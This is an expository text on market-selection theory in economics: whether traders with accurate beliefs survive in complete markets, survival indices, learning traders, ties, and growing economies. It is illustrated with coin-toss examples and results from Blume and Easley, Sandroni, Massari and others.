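Prices that respond to wealth also complicate the Kelly rule, which Breiman studied at odds that never change. Blume and Easley examined this in 1992 with a model in which each trader follows one rule for how much wealth to save and another for how to divide the savings among Arrow securities. The rules may come from maximising utility or from habit. If one trader's rules always give the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices reflect only those rules. This happens for a trader who saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anybody else and divides the savings in proportion to the true probabilities. The Kelly rule therefore wins when everyone saves the same fraction.

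Rational traders with correct beliefs need not follow the Kelly rule. Take the Carl who knows the truth and has a γ of 0.18, and suppose that all traders save the same fraction of their wealth. The others have logarithmic utility, believe that heads has a probability of 0.58, and start with almost all the wealth, so the price is about 0.58. Because heads is underpriced, Carl puts 68 per cent of his savings into it. His portfolio has an expected return of about 0.9 per cent a round, but his wealth typically shrinks by about 1.5 per cent a round relative to the others', so the market drives him out even though only he is right about the coin. If Carl had started with almost all the wealth, the price would have been close to 0.60, he would have split his savings about 60/40, and the market would have driven out the others. So the initial distribution of wealth can decide the winner when nobody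 follows the Kelly rule.

Bottazzi and Dindo (2010), in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, study a broader class of investment rules that respond to prices. If some trader uses the Kelly rule, prices come to reflect the true probabilities, whatever the others do. Without such a trader, each of two rules can grow faster at the prices the other sets, so neither trader takes all the wealth and prices keep fluctuating. The fractional Kelly bettors of the previous section survived together for this reason.

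*Evolutionary finance*, a line of research associated with Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé, extends the idea to assets other than Arrow securities. *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues, 2002) studies traders who reinvest all their wealth in a market where some bets may be unavailable. The winning rule is to divide wealth in proportion to each asset's expected share of the total payoff. Suppose there is one share that pays 3 after heads and 1 after tails, and one bond that pays 1 either way. The share provides three quarters of the total payoff after heads and half of it after tails, so with our coin the rule puts 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65 per cent of wealth into the share. A trader who follows this rule eventually owns everything, provided that the rule's portfolio keeps differing from the market portfolio,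 which contains every asset in proportion to its total value. The condition is needed because anyone who holds the market portfolio keeps a constant fraction of all wealth.

Carl's defeat at a price of 0.58 depends on the assumption that he saves the same fraction of his wealth as the others. If he instead chose how much to save by planning over an unlimited future, in the complete market of the previous section and with the same discount factor as the others, he would expect good returns and save about 1.9 per cent more than they do each round. The extra saving would more than offset the loss from his reckless portfolio, and his wealth would grow by about 0.4 per cent a round relative to theirs.

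## Why accurate traders win in complete markets

Whether Carl survives depends on whether he can choose how much to save, and the published results also depend on whether traders have this choice. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, saving rules are fixed, and the most accurate traders need not end up richest. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and showed that, among those with the same discount factor, the accurate ones prosper most. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended this result to every Pareto optimal allocation, however traders reach it.

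The theorem gives each trader a *survival index*, computed from the trader's discount factor and accuracy. A trader whose index is lower than another's vanishes with probability one. If all traders are equally patient, the ones with higher relative entropy vanish.

### The assumptions

The version in Blume and Easley's 2008 survey rests on six assumptions.

- There are finitely many traders, who live forever and consume a single good. In each period, one of finitely many events occurs.
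- The market is complete, and no trader considers how their own trades affect prices.
- The total endowment always stays between two fixed positive numbers, f and F, and every trader always has some endowment.
- Traders maximise time-separable expected utility. A trader adds up the utility of consumption in each period, weights each period by the discount factor raised to the power of the number of periods until then, and takes the expectation under their own belief. Yesterday's consumption does not affect how much today's is worth.
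- Utility rises smoothly with consumption, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and marginal utility (the utility added by a little more consumption) grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero.
- Every trader gives positive probability to every event that can happen. Blume and Easley lose nothing by assuming this, because anyone who violated it would vanish anyway.

No trader needs to have correct beliefs, and traders need not have the same utility function or similar starting wealth. The total endowment may also vary between its bounds.

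### The proof for independent draws

Suppose each period's event is an independent draw with fixed true probabilities p. Trader i knows the draws are independent but believes the probabilities are b_i.

Competitive trade in a complete market leads to a Pareto optimal allocation. A planner could reach any such allocation by dividing total consumption among the traders to maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each computed with that trader's own belief. The weight on trader i is λ_i, and each allocation corresponds to some set of weights. Anything true for all possible weights is therefore true of the market.

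Now suppose that the planner moves a little consumption from trader j to trader i after one particular run of t events. Write B_i for the probability that trader i gave to that run and u_i′(c_i) for trader i's marginal utility. The planner gains λ_i × β_i^t × B_i × u_i′(c_i) and loses the same expression for trader j. At the optimum, no transfer in either direction can help, so the two must be equal. This is the first-order condition, and it rearranges to

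u_i′(c_i) / u_j′(c_j) = (λ_j / λ_i) × (β_j / β_i)^t × (B_j / B_i).

With independent draws, B_i is the product of the probabilities that trader i gave to each event in the run. Write n_s for the number of times that event s has occurred. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

(1/t) log [u_i′(c_i) / u_j′(c_j)] = (1/t) log (λ_j / λ_i) + log β_j − log β_i + Σ_s (n_s / t) log (b_js / b_is).

The first term on the right shrinks to zero. By the law of large numbers, n_s/t tends to the true probability p_s, so the sum tends to D(p, b_i) − D(p, b_j), the difference between the two relative entropies. The whole right-hand side therefore tends to

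[log β_j − D(p, b_j)] − [log β_i − D(p, b_i)].

Each bracket is a survival index, so the definition is

survival index = log β − D(p, b).

If trader i has the lower index, the limit is positive, and the ratio of i's marginal utility to j's grows without bound. Trader j cannot consume more than F, so j's marginal utility never falls below u_j′(F), which is positive. Trader i's marginal utility must therefore grow without bound. This happens only if i's consumption tends to zero, so trader i vanishes.

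The lower bound on the endowment prevents all traders from vanishing, since someone must always consume at least an equal share of f. The upper bound matters more because, if the economy grew forever, trader j's marginal utility could fall to zero, and the ratio could grow without trader i vanishing.

The weights λ, which reflect the traders' initial wealth, disappear because the proof divides them by t, which grows without limit. Suppose Ann and Bob have logarithmic utility and equal discount factors, and Bob starts out a million times richer. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and Ann's log wealth relative to Bob's rises by 0.020 per toss on average, so she typically catches up after about 690 tosses.

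With a constant total endowment, prices converge to the belief of the trader with the highest index, if there is only one such trader. Ties for the highest index need a finer analysis.

### Selling consumption on the paths that occur

Under the first-order condition, the traders who thought a run of events more likely get more consumption if it happens. Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal wealth and sign all their contracts before the first toss, setting how much each will get after every possible sequence of 100 tosses. Bob buys consumption on the sequences with 55 heads or fewer and gives up consumption on the others. He thinks he has an 86 per cent chance of ending up richer than Ann, but the true chance is 18 per cent. Over 1,000 tosses, he would be more than 99.9 per cent sure of ending up richer.

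Both think they have made a good bargain. But as the number of tosses grows, it becomes nearly certain that about 60 per cent of them will be heads, and Bob has sold almost all his wealth in the sequences where that happens.

Bob can vanish even if he earns an income in every period, because a complete market allows him to sell his future income as well as his present wealth. After a long run of typical tosses, he still receives the income but owes almost all of it to Ann. Leoni points out in *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* that a trader with a secure endowment could always survive by refusing to trade, so vanishing must result from the trades.

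### Why risk aversion affects only the speed

The utility functions appear only on the left-hand side of the ratio equation. The right-hand side, which determines whether the ratio grows, contains only weights, discount factors and beliefs. Under the assumptions, a trader's consumption falls to zero as their marginal utility grows without bound, whichever utility function they have.

How fast Bob loses out to Ann depends on their risk aversion. If both have constant relative risk aversion γ, the logarithm of the ratio of Ann's consumption to Bob's grows by an average of 0.020/γ per toss. Bob's consumption falls to a thousandth of Ann's after about 170 tosses if γ is 0.5, 340 if γ is 1 and 1,700 if γ is 5.

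Suppose Bob is so rich that the price of heads is 0.50, and Ann has γ = 2. Ann bets more cautiously than a Kelly bettor, putting only 55 per cent of her savings into heads. Her bets still raise her wealth by about 1.5 per cent per toss relative to Bob's, but she saves about 0.5 per cent less than he does, because good investment opportunities make someone with γ above 1 feel rich enough to consume more now. Her net gain is 1.0 per cent, which is Bob's relative entropy, 0.020, divided by her γ of 2. The Carl who knows the truth bets more aggressively than a Kelly bettor and saves more than the others. His net gain is about 0.4 per cent a round, which is the others' relative entropy, 0.0008, divided by his γ of 0.18. Accuracy alone decides whether the net gain is positive or negative, because people who choose their saving and bets together offset a timid portfolio by saving less and a reckless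 one by saving more.

Risk aversion does affect who is richer among the losers. Suppose Fay believes 0.53 and has γ = 2, while Bob believes 0.5 and has γ = 5. If they are the only traders, Bob vanishes, because Fay is more accurate. If Ann joins them, both vanish, but Fay's consumption shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per toss and Bob's by 0.4 per cent, so Bob becomes ever richer relative to Fay. In *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, Massari (2017) proves that a new trader can reverse the relative performance of two others in this way. This happens because the losers trade at prices set by whoever dominates the market.

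### When patience outweighs accuracy

The conclusion that the most accurate trader wins assumes that traders are equally patient. Suppose Ann knows that the chance of heads is 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.95. Her relative entropy is zero, so her survival index is log 0.95 = −0.0513. Bob believes the chance is 0.5 and has a discount factor of β, so his index is log β − 0.0201. He outlasts her if β is greater than 0.95 × e^0.0201, which is about 0.969.

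| Bob's discount factor | Bob's survival index | Ann's index minus Bob's | Who vanishes | Long-run price of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.0714 | +0.0201 | Bob | 0.60 |
| 0.96 | −0.0610 | +0.0097 | Bob | 0.60 |
| 0.97 | −0.0506 | −0.0007 | Ann | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | −0.0302 | −0.0211 | Ann | 0.50 |

(The price is again measured against the cost of a certain payment, with a constant total endowment.)

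If both have logarithmic utility and Bob's discount factor is 0.97, he consumes 3 per cent of his wealth in each period and Ann consumes 5 per cent of hers. Ann's better bets gain her about 2.01 per cent a period on Bob, but her extra spending costs her about 2.08 per cent. She therefore ends up with nothing, even though she makes money from Bob for as long as they trade. Ann prefers to consume early, so her spending is not a mistake.

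The price then settles at 0.50, although Ann knew from the start that it should be 0.60. Blume and Easley accept that prices need not converge to the most accurate belief in the market when traders differ in patience. The error can be large. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 can put the probability anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.73 and still drive out an accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95.

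There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, close to the threshold, luck outweighs Bob's advantage for a very long time. At 0.97, his advantage is 0.0007 per toss, while the random part of the logarithm typically grows to 0.2 times the square root of the number of tosses. His advantage takes about 80,000 tosses to catch up.

Second, the discount factor applies to the time between bets. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.95 for a whole year. With one toss a year, Bob needs an annual discount factor above 0.969 to outlast her. With two, he needs 0.989. With three, he would need more than 1, which the theorem does not allow. On average, Bob's errors reduce his wealth relative to Ann's with every bet, while greater patience raises it only as time passes. In a market where people bet often, a plausible difference in patience therefore cannot make up for an error as large as Bob's,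 though it could make up for a much smaller one.

### What the two papers assumed about beliefs

The ratio equation holds even when draws are not independent. Whatever two traders believe, their beliefs enter it through the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole history. It is harder to find a usable measure of accuracy that predicts how this ratio will behave.

Sandroni let traders hold any probabilities over infinite sequences of events and proved two main results, which Beker (2016) sets out in the lecture *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*. The first applies when traders have equal discount factors and at least one of them "eventually makes accurate predictions". A trader does this if, as data accumulate, the largest gap between their probabilities and the true ones across all events, including events about the whole infinite future, shrinks to zero.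 Every such trader survives, everyone else vanishes, and the economy converges to one in which the remaining traders have rational expectations.

This standard requires more than forecasting the next event well. In an example of Beker's, a coin always lands heads, and a trader believes that the chance of heads on toss t is 1 − 1/t. The trader's forecasts for the next toss become almost perfect, but the trader always gives probability zero to every remaining toss landing heads, which is certain to happen. The probabilities the trader gave to heads on tosses 2 through t multiply to 1/t, which tends to zero, so the trader vanishes if somebody else is accurate in Sandroni's sense.

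Sandroni's second result covers markets where no trader meets the standard. He defines each trader's "entropy" as the logarithm of the trader's discount factor plus the long-run average of the expected log ratio of the trader's next-period probability to the true one. For independent draws, this is the survival index. A trader vanishes if another trader has a higher entropy, provided that the traders' next-period probabilities always stay within some fixed factor of the true ones.

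Blume and Easley's 2006 paper considers independent draws, more general processes and traders who learn. Its Theorem 8, which gives a condition for a trader to vanish when traders learn and have different discount factors, is wrong. Massari (2013) gave a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*. The proof above for independent draws does not use that theorem.

Massari attributes the problem to how both papers approximate the ratio of probabilities. Sandroni averages over time, which misses a gap that grows only as fast as the logarithm of time. Blume and Easley sum expected relative entropies without averaging, which can give the wrong answer when the gap is that small. Neither problem arises when beliefs are fixed and the survival indices differ, because the gap then grows in proportion to time.

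### Events that depend on the previous event

In a *Markov process*, the probabilities of the next event depend on the current one. Blume and Easley show that the survival index has the same form if the process can get from any event to any other. The index then uses the average of a trader's relative entropy after each event, weighted by how often that event occurs in the long run.

Suppose the chance of heads is 0.8 after heads and 0.3 after tails, so that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time overall. One trader believes that every toss has a 0.6 chance of heads, and another believes that the chance is 0.9 after heads and 0.2 after tails. The first trader is right about the overall frequency, while the second trader's beliefs imply that two thirds of tosses are heads. But the first trader's relative entropy is 0.092 after heads and 0.184 after tails, for a weighted average of 0.128. The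 second trader's weighted average is only 0.038, so if the two are equally patient, the first vanishes. Getting the long-run frequency right does not help a trader much if the market pays out on each toss and a rival can recognise streaks.

### Trading shares in long-lived assets

Blume and Easley's traders receive an endowment in every period and trade one-period Arrow securities. Sandroni used a model that Robert Lucas published in 1978, in which traders own shares in "trees", long-lived assets that pay dividends. All of the traders' wealth comes from the shares they start with. They trade these shares in every period, and there are enough different assets for this trading to reproduce any bet. Sandroni defines survival by wealth rather than consumption, but in his model wealth tends to zero exactly when consumption does.

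A share's value next period depends on its future price as well as its dividend. Kováč (2005), in *Speculation and Survival in Financial Markets*, points out that accurate traders therefore gain in two ways. They collect higher dividends on average, and they lose less from misjudging prices. To isolate the second effect, he studied traders with logarithmic utility and a single risky asset that pays one dividend at the end. Until then, they see public signals about the chance of a high dividend, revise their estimates and trade. The less accurate traders still lose almost all their wealth if there are enough signals, so bets on price changes alone are sufficient for selection.

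Kováč's result requires traders to know what the price would be after every possible next signal, even though they disagree about which signal is likely. When he removes this foresight, selection can stop. Traders who have constant beliefs and ignore future signals choose a portfolio once and have no reason to trade again, so they all survive. The complete-markets theorem also assumes this foresight when people trade period by period.

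### One large trader, or infinitely many small ones

Alchian and Friedman attributed selection to competition, which suggests that a trader large enough to move prices might escape it. Leoni tests this in a complete market where all traders have the same discount factor. One strategic trader knows how the others will respond and chooses her trades accordingly. The others are price-takers, represented by a single trader. If the price-takers' predictions eventually become accurate in Sandroni's sense, the strategic trader vanishes unless her predictions do too.

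An inaccurate trader's power over prices does not help her, because she uses it to carry out her mistaken plan. If she thinks tails is nearly certain, she wants to give up consumption after heads in exchange for consumption after tails. Market power lets her do this on terms she considers better, so she sells the consumption that she will turn out to need. In the formal proof, her first-order condition gains a term for the effect of her trades on the price, but this term is bounded and cannot stop her marginal utility from growing. The resulting allocation is generally not Pareto optimal, so selection does not require Pareto optimality.

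Leoni's proof needs two extra conditions on the price-takers' utility function. One of them, that marginal utility multiplied by consumption stays bounded, prevents the strategic trader from extracting unlimited wealth. Logarithmic utility satisfies both conditions, but constant relative risk aversion with γ above 1, which economists often assume, violates this one because the product grows without limit as consumption falls to zero. The proof therefore does not cover markets where price-takers are this risk-averse, although Leoni describes the conditions as satisfied by standard utility functions.

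Market power does protect a firm that has no rivals. In *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, Leoni (2008) studies a monopolist that buys contracts to hedge the cost of its inputs. Inaccurate beliefs reduce its long-run profit, but the profit stays positive unless the beliefs are extremely wrong, because no rival can take its customers. Once an accurate competitor enters, the inaccurate monopolist's profit tends to zero.

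The assumption that there are finitely many traders matters too. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari 2019) considers an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. In each period, somebody draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn, so they know the true chance of red. Each unskilled trader believes that the chance of red is fixed, and there is one such trader for every number between 0 and 1. All of the unskilled traders are wrong, because the true chance changes after every draw. But the fraction of red draws converges to some number, and one of the unskilled traders has believed in that number from the start.

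If γ is below 1, the skilled traders vanish. Each unskilled trader expects high returns on the sequences they consider likely, so the unskilled group saves more than the skilled traders do. The group's combined bets are as good as the skilled traders' bets, so its higher saving makes its wealth outgrow theirs. Within the group, the wealth goes to the traders whose beliefs happened to match the long-run fraction of red draws. Prices still become correct, although these traders survived by luck. The group's lead grows slowly, roughly as the square root of time if γ is one half, and it requires an unlimited variety of beliefs. With any finite list of fixed beliefs, the long-run fraction of red draws would almost certainly not be on the list, and every unskilled trader would vanish.

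## Learning traders, ties, and markets where nobody is right

Most of the traders so far have kept the same belief however the coin landed. Traders who learn from the tosses become more accurate over time, so comparing their initial accuracy is not enough to determine who survives. Survival depends on how much a trader loses in total while learning.

### Learning with the truth on the list

Suppose Ann knows that the chance of heads is 0.6. Gail is unsure whether it is 0.5 or 0.6, gives each a probability of one half, and updates by Bayes' rule. All traders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. Gail's probability for any sequence of tosses is the average of Ann's and that of Bob, who believes the chance is 0.5, so it is at least half of Ann's. Gail's wealth relative to Ann's therefore never falls below half of its starting value, and she survives. Easley and colleagues prove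 that any Bayesian with a finite list of possibilities that includes the truth survives against a trader who knew the truth from the start.

If Gail's list contained 0.5 and 0.7 instead, she would become nearly certain of 0.5, which has the lower relative entropy. She would then bet as Bob does, and Ann would drive her out. Anybody whose regret per round tends to zero would also drive her out, even if they started with no idea of the answer. This holds however small the error in the best item on her list.

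Easley and colleagues find two other ways for such a learner to fail, the first of which is careless updating. Suppose Gail gives her past evidence 10 per cent too much or too little weight at each toss, with equal chance. The errors average zero, but one of each leaves the old evidence with 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its proper weight, so she gradually forgets it. She never becomes certain of 0.6, her forecasts keep fluctuating, and any learner whose forecasts converge to the truth drives her out of the market.

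The second is a change in the coin. If Gail sees 10,000 tosses of the 60 per cent coin and somebody then swaps in a fair one, she typically needs about 9,900 more tosses before she thinks the fair coin equally likely. Easley and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount, 1/t² after toss t, to the probability of every item on the list and then rescaling. This stops any probability from shrinking almost to zero, so Gail would reach that point within roughly 900 tosses. If the coin never changes, she loses only a bounded amount by making the adjustment.

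### The cost of estimating more

Gail's list helped her a great deal. Hugo has no list and starts by treating every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 60 heads in 100 tosses he forecasts 61/102, or 0.598, and his forecasts converge to 0.6. Iris also allows that each toss may depend on the one before, so she estimates one chance of heads after heads and another after tails. Both estimates also converge to 0.6. Yet Hugo vanishes in a market with Ann or Gail, and Iris vanishes in a market with Hugo.

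Blume and Easley derive this from a standard result in statistics. Let d be the number of parameters that a Bayesian estimates, starting from a smooth prior that covers the truth. After t events, the log of the true probability of what happened, minus the log of the probability the learner gave it, is about

(d/2) log t,

plus terms that do not grow. The ½ comes from the size of the estimation error. After t tosses, the error in each estimate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error. It works out at about 1/(2t) per parameter. Adding this up over all the tosses gives half the logarithm of t for each parameter.

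The table compares Ann's wealth with that of the others, assuming that all began with equal wealth and that heads came up exactly 60 per cent of the time, whether the previous toss was heads or tails.

| Tosses | Ann's wealth ÷ Hugo's | Ann's wealth ÷ Iris's | Ann's wealth ÷ Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 | 33 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 330 | over 500 million |
| 10,000 | 81 | 3,200 | about 10⁸⁷ |
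| 1,000,000 | 810 | 320,000 | (larger still) |

After 100 tosses Hugo is slightly poorer than Bob, whose belief is wrong and never changes. Bob's error costs him the same amount on every toss, while Hugo's costs him less and less, so Hugo is far ahead of Bob by 1,000 tosses. Hugo falls behind Ann very slowly, with the gap becoming ten times as large after a hundred times as many tosses. Iris falls behind Hugo at the same rate.

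This is selection in the strict sense of the theorem, but it is so weak that almost any other difference between traders outweighs it. The effect of even a slight advantage in patience grows in proportion to time, so it eventually exceeds half the logarithm of time.

It is also reasonable for Iris to estimate two parameters. *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (Massari 2014) uses the same pair of learners to illustrate the disadvantage of redundant parameters, since Iris uses part of her data to learn that the previous toss does not matter. But if it does matter, as with the earlier coin whose chance of heads is 0.8 after heads and 0.3 after tails, Hugo settles on 0.6 for every toss, and after 100 typical tosses Iris would be about 70,000 times as rich as he is. The extra parameter protects her in that case at the expense of a small loss when tosses are independent,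 although she will eventually lose wealth to any trader who correctly assumed independence from the start.

### Ties

When two traders have equal survival indices, neither has an average advantage, and who is ahead depends on luck. Suppose a coin is fair and two traders are equally patient, but the first believes the chance of heads is 0.4 and the second believes it is 0.6. Each head multiplies the second trader's wealth relative to the first's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. If they start with equal wealth, the ratio is 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference is a random walk, meaning that it moves up or down at random with no tendency either way. It returns to zero infinitely often, so neither trader vanishes.

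The price equals the wealth-weighted average belief, so it is 0.5 when the two traders are equally rich, but they rarely are. Ten more heads than tails, a typical gap after 100 tosses, makes the second trader 58 times as rich as the first and puts the price at 0.597. The chance that the price is between 0.45 and 0.55 is 24 per cent after 100 tosses and 2.4 per cent after 10,000, so over time the price is nearly always close to one of the two wrong beliefs.

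Averaging the price over time does not correct it. In their 2006 draft, Blume and Easley said they believed that even the long-run average of prices could be wrong, and hoped to prove it. In this example the average never settles, because random walks spend long stretches on one side of zero. By the arcsine law, a classical result on coin tossing, there is about a 41 per cent chance that one of the two traders has been ahead for at least 90 per cent of the time, and this chance does not fall as they keep trading.

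A third trader might try to profit by copying whoever is ahead. Massari shows that this leads to ruin even if copying is free. The copier switches only after the new leader has moved ahead, so at each change of leader the copier bets the wrong way once and loses a third of their wealth relative to the new leader. In 10,000 tosses the lead changes about 40 times on average, and 40 changes leave the copier with about a ten-millionth of the leader's wealth. Comparing traders two at a time misses this, because each of the other two is sometimes far poorer than the copier. Massari's test instead compares each trader with a Bayesian who mixes everybody's beliefs. If traders are equally patient, a trader vanishes exactly when the probability they gave to the actual history becomes negligible relative to the mixture's.

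### How a correct trader can lose a tie

A trader must have the highest survival index to survive. Blume and Easley show that with more than three possible events, a trader with the highest index can still vanish, even one with correct beliefs.

Take a fair four-sided die. One trader knows it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95. Four others each have a favourite side, to which they give a probability of 0.4, with 0.2 for each of the rest. Their relative entropy is 0.050, and a discount factor of about 0.9986 compensates for it exactly, so all five have the same survival index. With logarithmic utility, the consumption of the trader who favours side k, relative to the correct trader's, is multiplied by

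2^(number of times side k has come up − a quarter of all rolls).

The correct trader keeps pace with all four other traders only while every side has come up about equally often. After 400 rolls, the side that has come up most often is typically about 10 above its expected count, and the trader who favours it consumes about a thousand times as much as the correct trader, if the two started equal.

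Whether the correct trader ever recovers depends on the number of sides. The excess counts add up to zero, so with four sides only three of them can vary freely, and these form a random walk in three dimensions. Such a walk eventually leaves any neighbourhood of its starting point for good, so the correct trader vanishes. With three sides, the walk is in two dimensions and keeps returning close to its start, although ever more rarely. The correct trader therefore survives, but the fraction of time in which it has an appreciable share of consumption shrinks to zero.

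The general result uses log-odds, which are the logarithms of a trader's probabilities for the other events divided by their probability for one reference event. Each trader's log-odds form a point in a space with one dimension fewer than there are events. If a trader's point lies strictly inside the region spanned by the other tied traders' points, some other trader does better no matter which events occur more often than expected. With four or more events, that trader vanishes. Traders at the corners survive, and each of them holds almost all the wealth infinitely often.

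No trader can be inside if all are equally patient, because tied traders then have the same relative entropy and their points are all corners. The result therefore needs unequal discount factors as well as four events, and it also needs an exact tie. If the correct trader's discount factor were 0.951 instead of 0.95, that trader would eventually own everything. But the advantage would be only 0.001 a roll, so the market would look much like the tied one for a very long time.

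Prices in the die example swing between the four mistaken beliefs. They are close to correct only when the four traders are about equally rich, and eventually the traders no longer are. A trader with correct beliefs was present from the start, and no trader had a better survival index.

### When traders lean on the price

In all these markets the price ends up no more accurate than the best trader. Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, find a way for the price to beat everybody. Their traders form a belief by mixing their own fixed view with the probability implied by the market:

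belief = (1 − α) × market probability + α × own view.

The weight α is constant, and a smaller α means the trader defers more to the market. With logarithmic utility this is the same as fractional Kelly betting, so the result that Kets and colleagues found in simulations extends to traders who plan their consumption.

In Dindo and Massari's example, a coin is fair, but one trader's own view of the chance of heads is 0.4 and the other's is 0.7. If they ignore the market, the first trader ends up with all the wealth and the price goes to 0.4. Suppose instead that both use α = 0.2, giving a weight of 0.2 to their own view and 0.8 to the market price. If the first trader becomes so rich that the price is about 0.4, the second believes 0.46, which is more accurate, and gains wealth. If the second becomes so rich that the price is about 0.7, the first believes 0.64 and gains, so neither can take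 over. Their beliefs are equally accurate when the price is 0.4875. The price fluctuates around that point and is more accurate on average than either trader's own view.

The improvement depends on which traders lean on the market price and how heavily. To survive, the second trader must give their own view a weight below two thirds. At a weight of 0.9, they still believe 0.67 when the price is 0.4, and they do not survive. If only the second trader leans on the market, both survive, but the market is only as accurate as the first trader. The traders' own views must also err in opposite directions. With views of 0.6 and 0.7, no mixture is more accurate than 0.6.

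As α becomes very small, the average relative entropy of the market probability tends to zero, provided that the truth lies between the views of the traders who lean. This holds even if no trader knows the truth. Dindo and Massari call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because traders who are almost sure that the market is right make it almost right. But if α were exactly zero for everybody, the price would be indeterminate, because there would be no views for it to reflect. A small α also means that traders barely disagree, so wealth moves slowly between them and a market that starts out wrong may take a long time to correct itself.

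These results use a wealth-weighted average of beliefs, which traders can infer from prices if they have logarithmic utility and the aggregate endowment is constant. Otherwise, prices differ from this average. When traders with the same constant relative risk aversion γ base their beliefs partly on prices and continue to disagree, the price is more accurate than the average belief if γ is above 1 and less accurate if γ is below 1.

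The rule plausibly describes a trader who has an opinion but suspects that the market price is more accurate. It is a rule of thumb that a trader who knew the truth would not need.

### A crowd with every possible belief

Traders whose fixed beliefs are varied enough can collectively match a trader who learns. Hugo gives each run of tosses the average of the probabilities that all possible fixed beliefs would give it. The crowd of unskilled traders from the urn example, with one trader for every possible chance of heads, collectively gives each run the same probability. With logarithmic utility, the crowd and Hugo therefore share the wealth in roughly constant proportions forever.

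With other attitudes to risk, one side wins however the coin behaves. Massari's 2014 draft shows that after t tosses, Hugo's consumption relative to the crowd's is roughly proportional to t^((γ − 1)/(2γ)). If γ is ½, this ratio falls to about a hundredth of its starting value after 10,000 tosses, and Hugo eventually vanishes. If γ is 2, it rises about tenfold, and the crowd eventually vanishes. As in the urn example, this happens because the crowd saves more than Hugo if γ is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

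Economies with finitely many traders give a different answer because they eventually single out the most accurate belief, and the differences in expected returns disappear once the other traders have lost their wealth. A market with a continuum of traders never singles out one belief. Real markets have finitely many traders, but Massari defends the continuum as an approximation to markets where people have not traded long enough to separate similar strategies. The approximation is reasonable even with 1,000 beliefs spaced 0.001 apart, because it takes several hundred thousand tosses to tell neighbouring beliefs apart, and until then the crowd behaves much as an infinite one would.

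The price became correct in the urn example even though the winners were only lucky, so an accurate price does not prove that skilled traders set it. Massari proves in the published version that the price becomes correct whenever traders with correct beliefs held some of the wealth at the start, because a belief can beat theirs only by fitting the actual events about as well.

### Traders who know different things

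All these traders see the same public record but disagree about how to interpret it. Mailath and Sandroni study traders who agree on the interpretation but receive different information and learn from prices. Each period, a signal gives a hint about the next dividend. Some traders see the signal, and the others try to infer it from the price. The model always gives a fixed fraction of total wealth to a noise trader with random beliefs, which keeps the price from fully revealing the signal. All the traders have logarithmic utility.

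The rational traders are Jo, Kim and Lee. Jo sees the signal whenever Kim does, and sometimes when Kim does not. Lee sees it only when neither Jo nor Kim does.

With little noise, prices reveal the signal to everyone, and all three survive. With moderate noise, the price reveals what a trader knows only if that trader's wealth is above a certain threshold. If Lee never sees the signal, Jo gets rich enough for the price to reveal her information, and Kim survives by reading the price. If Lee sees the signal even occasionally, Jo's wealth repeatedly drops below the threshold. Whenever it does, Kim loses to Jo and cannot catch up, so Kim vanishes while Jo and Lee survive. This happens even if Kim is informed almost all the time and Lee almost never, because Lee's information is exclusive, whereas Jo always knows what Kim knows.

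When there is a lot of noise, prices reveal little, and a trader's survival depends on how often they are informed. Lee's share of wealth can then fall to zero despite Lee's exclusive information, and the price stops reflecting what only Lee would have known. A trader who never has the signal alone can even end up with all the rational traders' wealth, if one rival also has the signal on some occasions and another rival has it on the rest.

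With a given amount of noise, a trader informed slightly less often than another also vanishes if the signals are weak enough, much as a trader with a slightly wrong belief does. But in general, comparing two traders isn't enough to tell which will survive, because a third trader's information changes what traders can learn from prices. Mailath and Sandroni ask readers to treat their results as examples, since they could solve the model only for logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley's survey adds a case in which traders must pay for information and the uninformed do not vanish.

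## Growing economies: when risk aversion decides who survives

The theorem for complete markets requires a ceiling on the total endowment, which keeps the winner's marginal utility from falling to zero. An economy that grows forever has no ceiling, and the winner's marginal utility falls at a rate that depends on the curvature of the winner's utility function. Risk aversion therefore helps decide who survives, whereas in a bounded economy it affects only the pace of selection.

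In a growing economy, a trader can consume more every year and still end up with a negligible share of total consumption. Economists who study such economies therefore say that a trader vanishes if their share tends to zero.

### The survival index with growth

Blume and Easley work out the case of constant relative risk aversion, where marginal utility is c^(−γ). Write a_i for trader i's share of total consumption, and suppose that the logarithm of the total rises by g per period. Putting this into the first-order condition, taking logarithms and dividing by the number of periods t gives, in the limit,

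In a growing economy with complete markets, a trader's survival depends on risk aversion as well as on patience and the accuracy of beliefs. Suppose trader i has discount factor β_i, constant relative risk aversion γ_i and beliefs b_i about states that are drawn independently each period with true probabilities p. Let a_i be the trader's share of total consumption at date t, D(p, b_i) the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the trader's beliefs, and g the average growth rate of log total consumption. Then, for any two traders i and j, with probability one, (1/t) [γ_j log a_j − γ_i log a_i] → [log β_j − D(p, b_j) − γ_j g] − [log β_i − D(p, b_i) − γ_i g]. If the right side is negative, trader j's consumption share goes to zero. When g is positive, lower risk aversion therefore favors survival, and a trader with inaccurate beliefs can drive out an equally patient trader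 with accurate beliefs by being sufficiently less risk averse.

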